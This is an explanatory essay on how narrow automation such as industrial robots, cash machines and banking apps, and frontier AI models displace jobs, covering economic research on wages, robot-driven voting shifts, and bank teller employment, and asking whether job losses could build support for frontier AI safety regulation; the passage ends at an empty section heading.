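# Job Losses from Narrow Automation and from Frontier AI Models, and What They Mean for AI Regulation

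## How automation removes jobs, and how narrow systems differ from frontier models

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Mechanical looms, tractors, industrial robots, banking apps and translation programs have all taken over paid work, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models have begun to do so too. Over the same few years, governments have started to write AI laws. Much of that law concerns a few very capable models, because legislators worry that such a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape human control. Job loss is a separate worry, and much of it comes from far simpler technology. Whether the two worries become linked in law or politics depends partly on evidence and partly on wording, since people use "AI" for everything from a phone menu to the newest chatbot.

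### Narrow, general and frontier

A narrow system is a machine or program, such as a welding robot, a banking app or a translation engine, built for one task or a few related ones. A general model can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, makes a similar distinction, though some systems are hard to classify. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general because researchers can adapt it to many problems in biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow and therefore outside its scope.

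As a working definition, a frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, normally among those trained with the most computing power. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability, danger and computing power, as well as the view that the term is hype, and concludes that nobody has settled the matter. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and lets the boundary move as the technology improves. The boundary moves fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A model can stop being a frontier model within a year and still do every clerical task it could do before.

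AI systems differ both in how many tasks they can do and in how much they cost to train. Arguments about jobs often conflate these differences by contrasting cheap, narrow automation with expensive frontier AI. Leading systems are both general and expensive, costing hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But many general models are not at the frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general models that fall short of the frontier on estimated computing power.

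Smaller developers can also build capable models through distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Such models are also cheap to run. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The $2,500 also covers only the hardware to run a model, and training it may have cost much more. Still, a small model can be both cheap and general, and a firm that wants to replace its invoice clerks may need nothing bigger.

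Workers may not be able to tell from a product what kind of model it runs on. For example, a company may use another company's general model, which could do thousands of tasks, to build a chatbot that only handles customer service.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer, and the amount varies from law to law. Thresholds are convenient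 for lawmakers because developers can estimate training compute before training starts. But training compute does not measure how many people a model will replace. A welding robot, for example, may be expensive and still involve little or no training compute.

### Tasks, wages and output

Looking at tasks before jobs helps explain why a simple machine can harm workers more than a clever one. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides production into tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, and a firm can assign each of these to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. Automation lets capital take over a task that people did. The immediate result is displacement, in which workers lose the task and labour's share of income falls.

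What Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect works against this. If a machine does a task for less, costs fall and output rises, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken over. In their model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation may raise or lower it. Computers removed a lot of clerical work, for example, but they also brought new tasks such as programming, database design and computer security.

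The algebra is simple in outline. The tasks lie on a line of length one, from N − 1 to N. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income is N − I. Automation raises I and shrinks the share, while new tasks raise N and enlarge it. What employers pay out in total then follows from an identity:

Wage bill = output × labour's share

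Output here means value added, which is the value of what an economy produces minus the cost of the materials it buys. Suppose a local economy has an output of 1,000 and workers receive 60% of it. A new machine takes over some of their tasks, and their share drops to 55%. The change in the wage bill then depends entirely on how much output grows.

| | Output | Labour's share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
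| Before the machine | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After, output up 0.5% | 1,005 | 55% | about 553 |
| After, output up 9.1% | 1,091 | 55% | 600 |
| After, output up 15% | 1,150 | 55% | about 633 |

With growth of 0.5%, workers as a group lose about 8% of their total pay. Output would have to rise about 9% to keep that total unchanged. Total pay is the number of jobs multiplied by average pay, so the loss could mean 8% fewer jobs at the old wage, the same number of jobs at 8% lower pay, or some of each. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not model this split, which depends on how many people stop working when pay falls and on imperfections in the labour market.

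The 0.5% figure follows from a formula in *Automation*, Restrepo's (2023) review of the field. For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly the automated tasks' share of costs multiplied by the proportion the machine saves on them. In the example, a machine takes over tasks worth 5% of output. If it does them 10% more cheaply than people did, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers can therefore replace them in all of these tasks while barely raising productivity.

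### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, and so creates little new demand for labour. Their example is automated customer service, which has displaced human agents even though people generally think it is poor. Self-checkout is another common example. *Beware the Mediocre Robots!* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the point with a super-robot and a mediocre robot. Both replace the same workers, but only the super-robot generates enough wealth to raise demand for labour elsewhere. A mediocre system can therefore cause a larger net loss of jobs than an impressive one.

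Whether a system is narrow or general does not determine whether it is a so-so technology. The horse-powered reaper was a very narrow machine, and it was part of a boom. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite figures showing that labour's share of income in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Yet demand for labour rose in the country as a whole, because activity moved into industry, which paid a larger share of its income to workers and created many new kinds of factory job. A chatbot built on a frontier model would be so-so if it saved its owner only a few per cent.

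The gain from automation also varies by place, because the saving depends on the wages of the workers replaced. A machine that replaces scarce, well-paid workers brings a larger gain than the same machine replacing plentiful, low-paid ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this might explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has reduced the supply of production workers, than in the United States.

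Firms adopt so-so machines because even a tiny saving is worth having, and because they do not pay for the harm to the people they let go. Acemoglu gave further reasons in an interview with the business writer Brown, *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*. Some systems shift work onto the customer. Some firms hope to gather data and improve the technology later, and others fall for hype. Acemoglu's example of hype is Tesla's attempt to automate its California car plant completely, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake.

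Popular versions of this argument tend to leave out a serious limit. Restrepo shows that automation lowers a group's real wages and employment only if the cost saving is small and the workers cannot easily move to other tasks. If they can move by accepting a slight pay cut, the loss is spread across everybody and the productivity gain outweighs it. In Restrepo's model, where markets are competitive and firms can obtain as much capital as they want at a steady price, any saving raises the average wage, because firms keep investing and output grows by more than the initial saving suggests. The 0.5% case therefore probably describes a town or a trade in the years after a machine arrives better than a whole country in the long run. Hand-weaving is the classic example. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) recounts that wages and employment in the trade fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread,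 and many thousands of artisans lost their work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how the balance between displacement and new tasks has shifted in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks added back only 0.35%. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per capita fell from 2.5% to 1.33% a year.

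These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at labour's share in each industry, subtracted what changes in wages and the price of capital could explain, and attributed any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. This method could mistake other causes of a falling labour share, such as weaker unions or greater market power, for automation. A later study by the same two economists, which Restrepo reviews, partly addresses this problem. It found that greater use of robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software accounted for about half of the fall in labour's share across US industries between 1987 and 2016, and the relationship held after controlling for price mark-ups, sales concentration and union decline. ChatGPT came out five years after the period covered by the first study, so the displacement measured in that study came overwhelmingly from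 narrow systems.

### Layoffs, empty posts and people never hired

Displacement can happen without dismissals. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks, of whom ten leave each year. It buys software and fills none of the vacancies. After three years 70 clerks remain, and the reduction does not appear in layoff records. If the business was growing and the insurer would otherwise have created 20 new posts, those jobs are lost too, though nobody can identify who would have held them. Layoffs, unfilled vacancies and reduced hiring all count as displacement, but they affect different people. Reduced hiring mostly hurts those trying to enter a trade.

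General models may remove jobs mainly by reducing hiring. Tawil suggests that law firms, consultancies and banks could keep their senior people and take on far fewer juniors each year. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) examines job postings and raises the possibility that firms will shift hiring away from the work most exposed to the technology. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do or is being used to do, and it is not a forecast of job losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general models, including jobs in which the model would make the worker more productive.

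Net job loss is the number of jobs lost minus the number created by new demand and new tasks. The insurer cut 50 jobs. If the software company hires 15 people and cheaper policies create work for ten more sales agents, the net loss is 25. Over long periods, automation can be followed by a great deal of new work. Tawil notes that 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Such long-term growth does little for a 58-year-old clerk who loses a job now, and many people can suffer hardship even when the net loss is zero.

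Evidence from single firms is a poor guide to automation's net effect on jobs. Firms that automate often end up employing more people than their competitors, but they also take sales from those competitors, which then shrink. Restrepo warns that such comparisons miss both the size of the overall productivity gain and how easily displaced workers find other work, so they are of little use for judging what happens to jobs and wages in the economy as a whole.

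### From lost jobs to support for AI safety rules

Job loss could in principle build political support for regulating frontier models, but this would take three steps, and each can fail. People who lose work, or are afraid of losing it, have to blame AI. They then have to demand rules on AI. Finally, that demand has to extend to frontier safety regulation, meaning rules to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models, such as testing, incident reporting and security duties.

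The first difficulty is that people may not know why they lost a job or can't find one. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications can't see whether automation was the cause, and may blame the economy, immigrants or bad luck. A bank clerk whose branch has closed may blame the bank and never think of a phone app as AI. People can also blame AI wrongly, as when an employer cites it to explain cuts that would have happened anyway. What people believe matters more for politics than the true cause, so they could well blame frontier models for jobs that narrow systems removed.

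An angry or anxious worker may want money, retraining, a stronger union or a different government. Tawil recommends that policymakers prepare for AI's effects on work with better data, wage insurance and training programmes, none of which places a duty on AI developers.

The third and last link looks the weakest at first glance, because the remedies differ so much. People who want AI regulated because of job losses will most naturally want workplace rules, which limit how employers may use technology on workers or in place of them. A legislature can pass all of those rules without regulating frontier models. It can also require developers to test whether a model would help with biological weapons, and a model that passes may still replace translators. The link holds only if voters treat AI as a single problem or politicians package the two kinds of rules together.

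Job loss could lead only a small share of displaced workers to support frontier safety rules, even if a moderate share drops out at each step. If, purely for illustration, half of displaced workers blamed AI, half of those wanted AI rules, and half of those also wanted frontier safety rules, job loss would have led one displaced worker in eight to support frontier rules. A survey finding that displaced workers favour such rules would not prove that job loss was the reason, since people can also favour them because they fear a catastrophe. It would be more useful to compare people who have lost work to a machine, or expect to, with otherwise similar people who have not and do not expect to.

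## Industrial robots: jobs lost and votes changed

Economists have studied industrial robots more closely than most other narrow systems, partly because a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, has counted them by country and industry since the early 1990s. The federation defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine, where "multipurpose" means only that a factory can switch the same arm from welding to painting or packing. Looms and cranes don't count, because they do a single task or need an operator. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used these counts in *Robots and Jobs* to estimate how many American jobs robots had eliminated. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers, and carmakers had more robots than any other industry.

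### Isolating the effect of robots

Simply comparing places with many robots and places with few would mislead. A carmaker may buy robots because its union has won higher wages, and a recession in Detroit may cut jobs and robot orders together. Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to isolate the robots that arrived because robots had become better. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They had no count of robots in each zone, so they inferred a zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

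Exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Exposure here describes a place, not an occupation. Suppose robots in car making rise by 10 per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with 20% of its workers in car plants then has an exposure of 2, and a zone with 2% has 0.2. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted a small amount for robots that an industry would have added simply by growing.

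They then recalculated exposure using the rise in robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them: Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that it was a poor guide to American adoption. They used job shares from 1970, before the robots came. This European version serves as an instrumental variable, meaning something that predicts how many robots American factories bought but should have no other connection to American jobs, since a slump in Detroit, for example, does not make Swedish factories buy robots.

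The design fails if some other shock hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe, and Chinese competition is the most obvious candidate. But within manufacturing, industries that bought more robots tended to face slower growth in Chinese imports, with a correlation of −0.39. The zones later most exposed to robots had also followed similar trends to other zones from 1970 to 1990. Dropping the ten or so most exposed zones, many of them in Michigan, made the estimated effect on employment somewhat larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no comparable losses from investment in other information technology or in capital generally, which fits their theory that machines hurt workers when they take over tasks, not simply because firms own more machines.

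### How many jobs American robots removed

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the local and national effects of one extra robot per thousand workers. The local estimates compare zones more exposed to robots with less exposed ones, and the national estimates add benefits that spread across the country.

| | Share of population in work | Hourly wages | Jobs lost per robot | Jobs lost to the 120,000 robots added, 1993–2007 |
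|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 | about 756,000 |
| National | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 | about 400,000 |

The loss of six jobs per robot exceeds the direct effect, since Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people. The rest of the loss occurs because welders laid off from a plant spend less, so nearby shops, builders and hairdressers lose business. Manufacturing accounted for only a little over a third of the fall in local employment.

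The local figure overstates the national loss because robots also benefit people in other zones. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Oregon, and the profits go to owners who may live anywhere. A comparison between zones can't measure a gain that all zones share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo added those gains using a model of trade between zones. They assumed, among other things, that a robot cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by about 30%. Because the national figures depend on such assumptions, they advise more caution about them. Their 2017 draft put the effects at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages, so the 400,000 figure is best read as a rough estimate.

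When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment loss per robot shrank by about 40% and the wage loss grew by about 40%. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected places and that this brought some of the jobs back. This would look like a recovery in a count of lost jobs, even though the wage loss had grown.

Most of the losses were among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Men lost more employment than women, and wages fell mainly for low and middle earners. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with postgraduate degrees.

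A loss of 400,000 jobs is serious for the areas affected but small for a country with well over 100 million workers. Measured the same way, at the local level, competition from Chinese imports cut the share of people in work by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times as much as robots did.

### Automation and the wage gap since 1980

The later study by Acemoglu and Restrepo that linked automation, including robots, to about half of the fall in labour's share of income also looked at pay. According to Acemoglu, as reported in MIT News's *Study: Automation drives income inequality*, automation explains 50 to 70% of the changes in inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to about 2016.

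"Automation" in that study covers dedicated machinery and specialised software as well as robots. Restrepo gives computer-controlled lathes, cash machines and self-checkouts as examples of the machinery, and custom programs for managing stock, customers and staff as examples of the software. Almost all of this automation is narrow.

Acemoglu and Restrepo combined data on 49 industries with the pay of roughly 500 groups of workers, defined by gender, education, age, ethnicity and immigration status. They compared groups that had specialised in tasks machines took over with groups that had not. They estimate that automation cut real wages by 8.8% for men without a high school degree and by 2.3% for women without one. MIT News reports that the real earnings of men without a high school degree have fallen by 15% in total since 1980.

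The 50 to 70% figure describes how workers gained or lost relative to one another, not how much automation destroyed. According to Restrepo, the same work found that automation raised the general level of wages by about 6%, so the average worker could gain while a man who left school at 16 lost.

The size of the estimate is disputed. Acemoglu told MIT News that the findings were controversial because they gave automation a much bigger role than anyone else had, and left less for other causes such as weaker unions and market concentration. Patrick Kline, an economist at Berkeley, called the result intriguing and expected it to reopen the debate about how much technology matters compared with labour market institutions. The question is hard to settle partly because these causes interact. Acemoglu acknowledges that workers' bargaining power affects how fast firms automate, so a study can't cleanly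 assign one share of inequality to automation and another to unions.

### Why Germany and single firms look different

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Germany. According to *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China*, Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there but that new service jobs made up for the loss. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* puts the manufacturing loss at about two jobs per robot.

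The German and American findings are closer than they look. If manufacturing accounts for a little over a third of the six jobs that an American zone loses per robot, its manufacturing loss is also about two jobs per robot. The findings differ on services, which grew in German regions with more robots and shrank in the American ones.

Nobody has settled why, but some reasons are plausible. Germany makes a lot of robotics equipment as well as using it. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, it exports more than six times as much of this equipment per worker as the United States, so German towns may keep some of the gains that American towns lose. Germany's shortage of production workers may also have raised the gain from each robot.

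Results elsewhere fall between these cases. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* also cites research on European regions that found one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local effect in America. *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China* reports that a 10% rise in robot density was associated with 1.1% more high-tech jobs, but also with job losses in farming and mining. This is an association across industries, which is weaker evidence than the American research design provides.

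Firm-level studies, in which adopters usually grow relative to their competitors, seem to contradict the American result more sharply. Restrepo's formula for this comparison shows why the growth should be no surprise:

Change in adopter's jobs = (ε − λ) × productivity gain − displacement

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and λ measures how easily a firm can substitute one task for another. If ε is large, a small price cut wins a firm many more orders, and the extra work can outweigh the tasks it has handed to machines.

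But many of the orders that robot adopters gain come from rivals. Suppose two parts makers have 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts 20 welding jobs, lowers its prices, and hires 30 people in other roles to fill new orders. It now employs 110. Its rival loses those orders and shrinks to 75. A study comparing the two would find the adopter 35 jobs ahead, although the two firms together have lost 15. The comparison could look much the same if their total employment had risen. Firm studies therefore can't overturn the estimate for a whole commuting zone, which also counts workers at local rivals.

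Restrepo points out that comparisons between industries have the same weakness, though there it can bias the results in the opposite direction. Falling employment in a robot-heavy industry does not prove that workers as a whole lost out, because they may have moved to other industries. The commuting-zone design handles this better because it counts everyone employed in the area, whatever their industry.

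### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, examined whether robots helped to elect Donald Trump. They used the same kind of exposure measure for robots added between 2011 and 2015, and compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

Before any adjustments, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2.0-point larger swing to the Republicans. But more exposed counties also had less educated populations and higher unemployment, and were more often rural. When Frey and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and for manufacturing, Chinese imports and routine work, the figure fell to 1.2 points. When they compared only counties in the same state, it fell to 0.5. At that rate, the swing would be about 0.4 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile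 of exposure than in one at the 25th.

They then tried two instrumental variables. The first replaced the 2011 mix of local industries with the 1980 mix and, still comparing within states, gave an estimate of 1.3 points. The second also used European robot adoption and gave 6.8 points, with a standard error of 5.9. That estimate is too imprecise to be useful, because European adoption barely predicted American adoption in this version. The 1.3-point estimate still relies on American robot purchases, so it would be distorted if something else happened to American car plants between 2011 and 2015 that both led them to buy robots and changed how their workers voted.

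Frey and colleagues used the 1.3 figure to estimate how the 2016 election would have gone if exposure to robots had grown more slowly. With 10% less growth, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. With 75% less, she would also have won Wisconsin. With 95% less, she would have won Pennsylvania as well, by 0.01% of the vote, which would have given her the presidency.

This result is fragile because it depends on 0.01% in one state. With the 0.5 estimate, the same calculation flips Michigan but leaves Wisconsin and Pennsylvania Republican, so Trump still wins. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the campaign would have changed. It is reasonable to conclude that robots moved some votes towards Trump, but much less safe to say they decided the election.

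County results also can't show which voters switched. The swing may have come from laid-off machinists, their neighbours, or shopkeepers who had lost customers.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The main difficulty was deciding which voters counted as exposed to robots. A person's current job is a bad guide, because robots may already have pushed that person out of factory work and into a shop job, where the risk from robots looks low. Robots may also have kept a young man from getting the car plant job he would once have had.

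Anelli and colleagues got around this by estimating which jobs someone with a given background would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived. They weighted each job by how easily a machine could do it, then multiplied the result by the pace of robot adoption in the voter's country at the time. Both the shop worker and the young man count as exposed under this measure. But exposure here is a prediction about a type of person, and nobody in the data need have lost a job to a robot.

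According to Bocconi University, the researchers' employer, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 3.5 percentage points, a large effect given that average support for such parties in the sample was about 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link to voting held after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, worries about status and the effects of globalisation.

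Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, reports that exposed voters also moved towards the radical left, though significantly less than towards the radical right. Stanig told Dolan he suspected that the decline of trade unions partly explained the turn to the right, but the three researchers had not yet tested this. Stanig also warned against reading the study as proof that economics matters and culture does not.

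Together, the American and European studies are good evidence that robots changed votes. The European evidence is stronger because it concerns individuals and covers many elections. But the parties and the candidate that gained votes had nationalist platforms, so their gains do not by themselves show that voters wanted machines regulated.

### Blame for trade and immigration

Some of the anger over automation appears to be directed at foreigners, although limiting immigration would not stop factories from buying robots. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after researchers adjusted for the usual explanations of such views. These workers had not necessarily lost work to automation, and a survey taken at one moment can't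 prove that the risk caused their opinions.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that politicians find offshoring a better target than automation, even if machines eliminate more jobs. When a firm moves a plant to Mexico, voters can point to a group of outsiders who gained from it, but there is no such group when the firm installs robots.

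Some displaced workers do blame technology, though. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work. Among those able to work, 35% gave replacement by technology as a reason, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas. Respondents could give several reasons, and the most common, at 66%, was a lack of good jobs. Many people apparently blame both technology and offshoring.

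Ignorance alone does not seem to explain misplaced blame. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, showed participants evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than trade or immigration did. Participants kept their views on trade and immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

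Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* reports a similar result among Americans who read a story about automation. The story did not raise their support for government intervention, partly because of their ideas about what is fair. The exception was people who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition. Within this group, those who did not get the story favoured nationalist policies more than other people did, but this difference disappeared among those who learned the cause of the job loss. Information may therefore change whom people blame when they have a personal stake, even if it does not change the views of the wider public. This result comes from one subgroup in one experiment and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

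An average effect can also be zero because people's views move in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that most saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Giving them scientific findings on automation and jobs reduced these fears and changed their policy demands in different directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

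These experiments show that facts alone don't turn worry about robots into a demand for policy. But reading a paragraph in a survey is a weak substitute for losing a job, or for a year of campaigning by a party that blames machines, so the experiments don't test what a determined politician could do.

### Did anyone demand rules on robots?

Workers harmed by machines have demanded restrictions before. Frey and colleagues describe riots against machinery in Lancashire in 1779, the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813 and many petitions to the British parliament. Most of these workers had no vote, and the government sided with the machines' owners.

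Most Americans supported limits on automation when pollsters proposed them in 2017. In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 adults that year, which Frey and colleagues also cite, 58% said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Pew also found that year that 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work. These would be drastic workplace rules. But respondents could agree to them without giving anything up, and the figures cover the whole public, most of whom had lost nothing to a robot.

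*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the right comparison. It found that people on average thought well of new technology at work and had little desire to slow it down. This seems at odds with the Pew numbers and suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People who were worried about technology did want governments to slow it, in both the survey analysis and an experiment. There was little sign that they wanted more compensation for those who lose out, such as better benefits, which is what economists tend to recommend.

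At least among people worried about automation, there is therefore demand for rules on machines, but there is no evidence that it decided anyone's vote. Robots eliminated jobs and shifted elections, but much of the political gain went to nationalists, and support for limiting machines appeared only in survey answers. The robot studies can't test whether that support would extend to frontier safety regulation, because the latest elections they cover were in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

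## Bank tellers and cashiers: cash machines, phone apps and self-checkout

Cash machines took over work inside bank branches that stayed open, much as welding robots do in factories, and the number of tellers in the United States kept rising. Then customers began to bank on their phones, many branches were no longer needed, and the number of tellers fell by 44% between 2007 and 2023. Self-checkout in shops is an equally simple technology, but its effect on jobs is much harder to measure.

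The economist James Bessen assembled the early teller figures from scattered sources, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) describes. The figures from 2002 to 2023 come from a government survey of employers, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for 2004, 2007, 2011, 2020 and 2023. The 2025 figure comes from a separate set of projections, in the Bureau's *Tellers*, so its small difference from the 2023 figure means little.

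| Year | Tellers in the US | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about 500,000 | |
| 2002 | 526,750 | +1,600 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | +13,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | +18,400 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −16,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | −13,400 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | −27,600 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −800 |

### Cash machines made branches cheaper

The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, but the number of tellers still rose by about 5%. The total workforce grew much faster, so tellers were already becoming a smaller share of it.

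Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, argues that technology of this kind moves workers into different jobs more than it eliminates them. His explanation for the tellers rests on a simple identity:

Tellers = branches × tellers per branch

Cash machines cut the number of tellers an average urban branch needed from about 21 to about 13, according to Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to win customers, an example of the productivity effect within a single occupation. The number of urban branches grew by over 40%.

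A 40% increase in urban branches isn't enough to offset the drop from 21 tellers per branch to 13, though. It would leave about 13% fewer urban tellers, and keeping their number steady would have taken an increase of about 60%. The national total still rose, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps growth outside the cities or a mismatch in the years the figures cover.

Banks also opened branches because states, and then the federal government, loosened the legal limits on branching. Only 14 states let banks open branches statewide in 1975, but all but three did by 1990, according to Jayaratne and Strahan in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*. The federal Riegle-Neal Act then allowed interstate branching nationwide in 1997. Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2024), in *Banks in Space*, found that large banks grew rapidly after deregulation, mostly by adding branches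 in new places.

Bessen acknowledges that deregulation played a part, but his figures can't show how large a part, because cash machines and deregulation spread over the same years. If deregulation was the main reason teller numbers held up, then cash machines did eliminate teller jobs, and a one-off change in the law offset the loss. The teller story would then be much less reassuring for workers facing automation today, who can't count on a similar change.

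### Phone apps made branches unnecessary

In March 2026 the writer David Oks challenged the optimistic reading of this history in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. He was responding to an interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, said that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Oks distinguishes between automating tasks within a job and making the workplace unnecessary. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, and those branches were still worth having because customers needed them for other things. A banking app lets customers do most of their business without a branch.

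In Bessen's identity, the cash machine lowered the number of tellers per branch and helped to raise the number of branches. The phone app lowers both, because a bank with fewer visitors needs fewer branches and fewer tellers in each. Banking by phone may well save banks and customers more than the cash machine did, but little of that saving goes into hiring tellers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly attributes past growth in teller jobs to the spread of branches, and the expected decline to online tools, such as those that let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it. A law Congress passed in 2003 helped make such deposits possible by letting banks process images of cheques without moving the paper.

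Branch closures explain only part of the fall in teller jobs. The US had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak around 2010 and has since lost roughly 20,000, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. If staffing per branch had stayed the same, a loss of that size would have removed a little over a fifth of teller jobs, which is about half the actual fall. The rest came from branches that stayed open, which by this rough calculation have over a quarter fewer tellers each. (It is rough partly because credit unions employ tellers too.)

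Some of that reduction fits Oks's argument, since branches with fewer visitors need fewer tellers. But some of it may come from the older kind of task automation. The bureau describes cash machines that can issue debit cards, and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches.

### Evidence that phones closed branches

Two studies come close to isolating the effect of phones. In *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022) studied the gradual spread across American counties of 3G, the mobile networks that made phone banking practical. They found that full 3G coverage cut the number of branches in a county by 1.4%. Counties with younger populations lost more than twice as many branches as older counties, as we would expect if branches closed because customers switched to their phones.

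Phone companies might have built 3G first in places where banks were about to close branches anyway. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues also used lightning strikes as an instrumental variable for 3G coverage, because lightning makes networks more expensive to maintain and so slowed construction. This analysis confirmed the effect.

Koont (2023), in *The Digital Banking Revolution*, compared banks instead of counties. In the iPhone's early years, only AT&T carried it in the United States, so a bank whose customers lived in areas with good AT&T coverage had more reason to build an app. After adjusting for overall mobile coverage, Koont found that banks closed 5.9% of their branches within a given county after going digital.

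Both effects are small compared with the loss of a fifth of all branches. This is partly because comparisons like these, as in the robot studies, miss changes that happened everywhere at once, such as a shift in customers' habits that led even banks without apps to close branches. The studies are good evidence that phone banking leads banks to close branches, but they can't show that it caused most of the closures, and neither measures the number of tellers.

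### Mergers, the 2008 crisis and low interest rates

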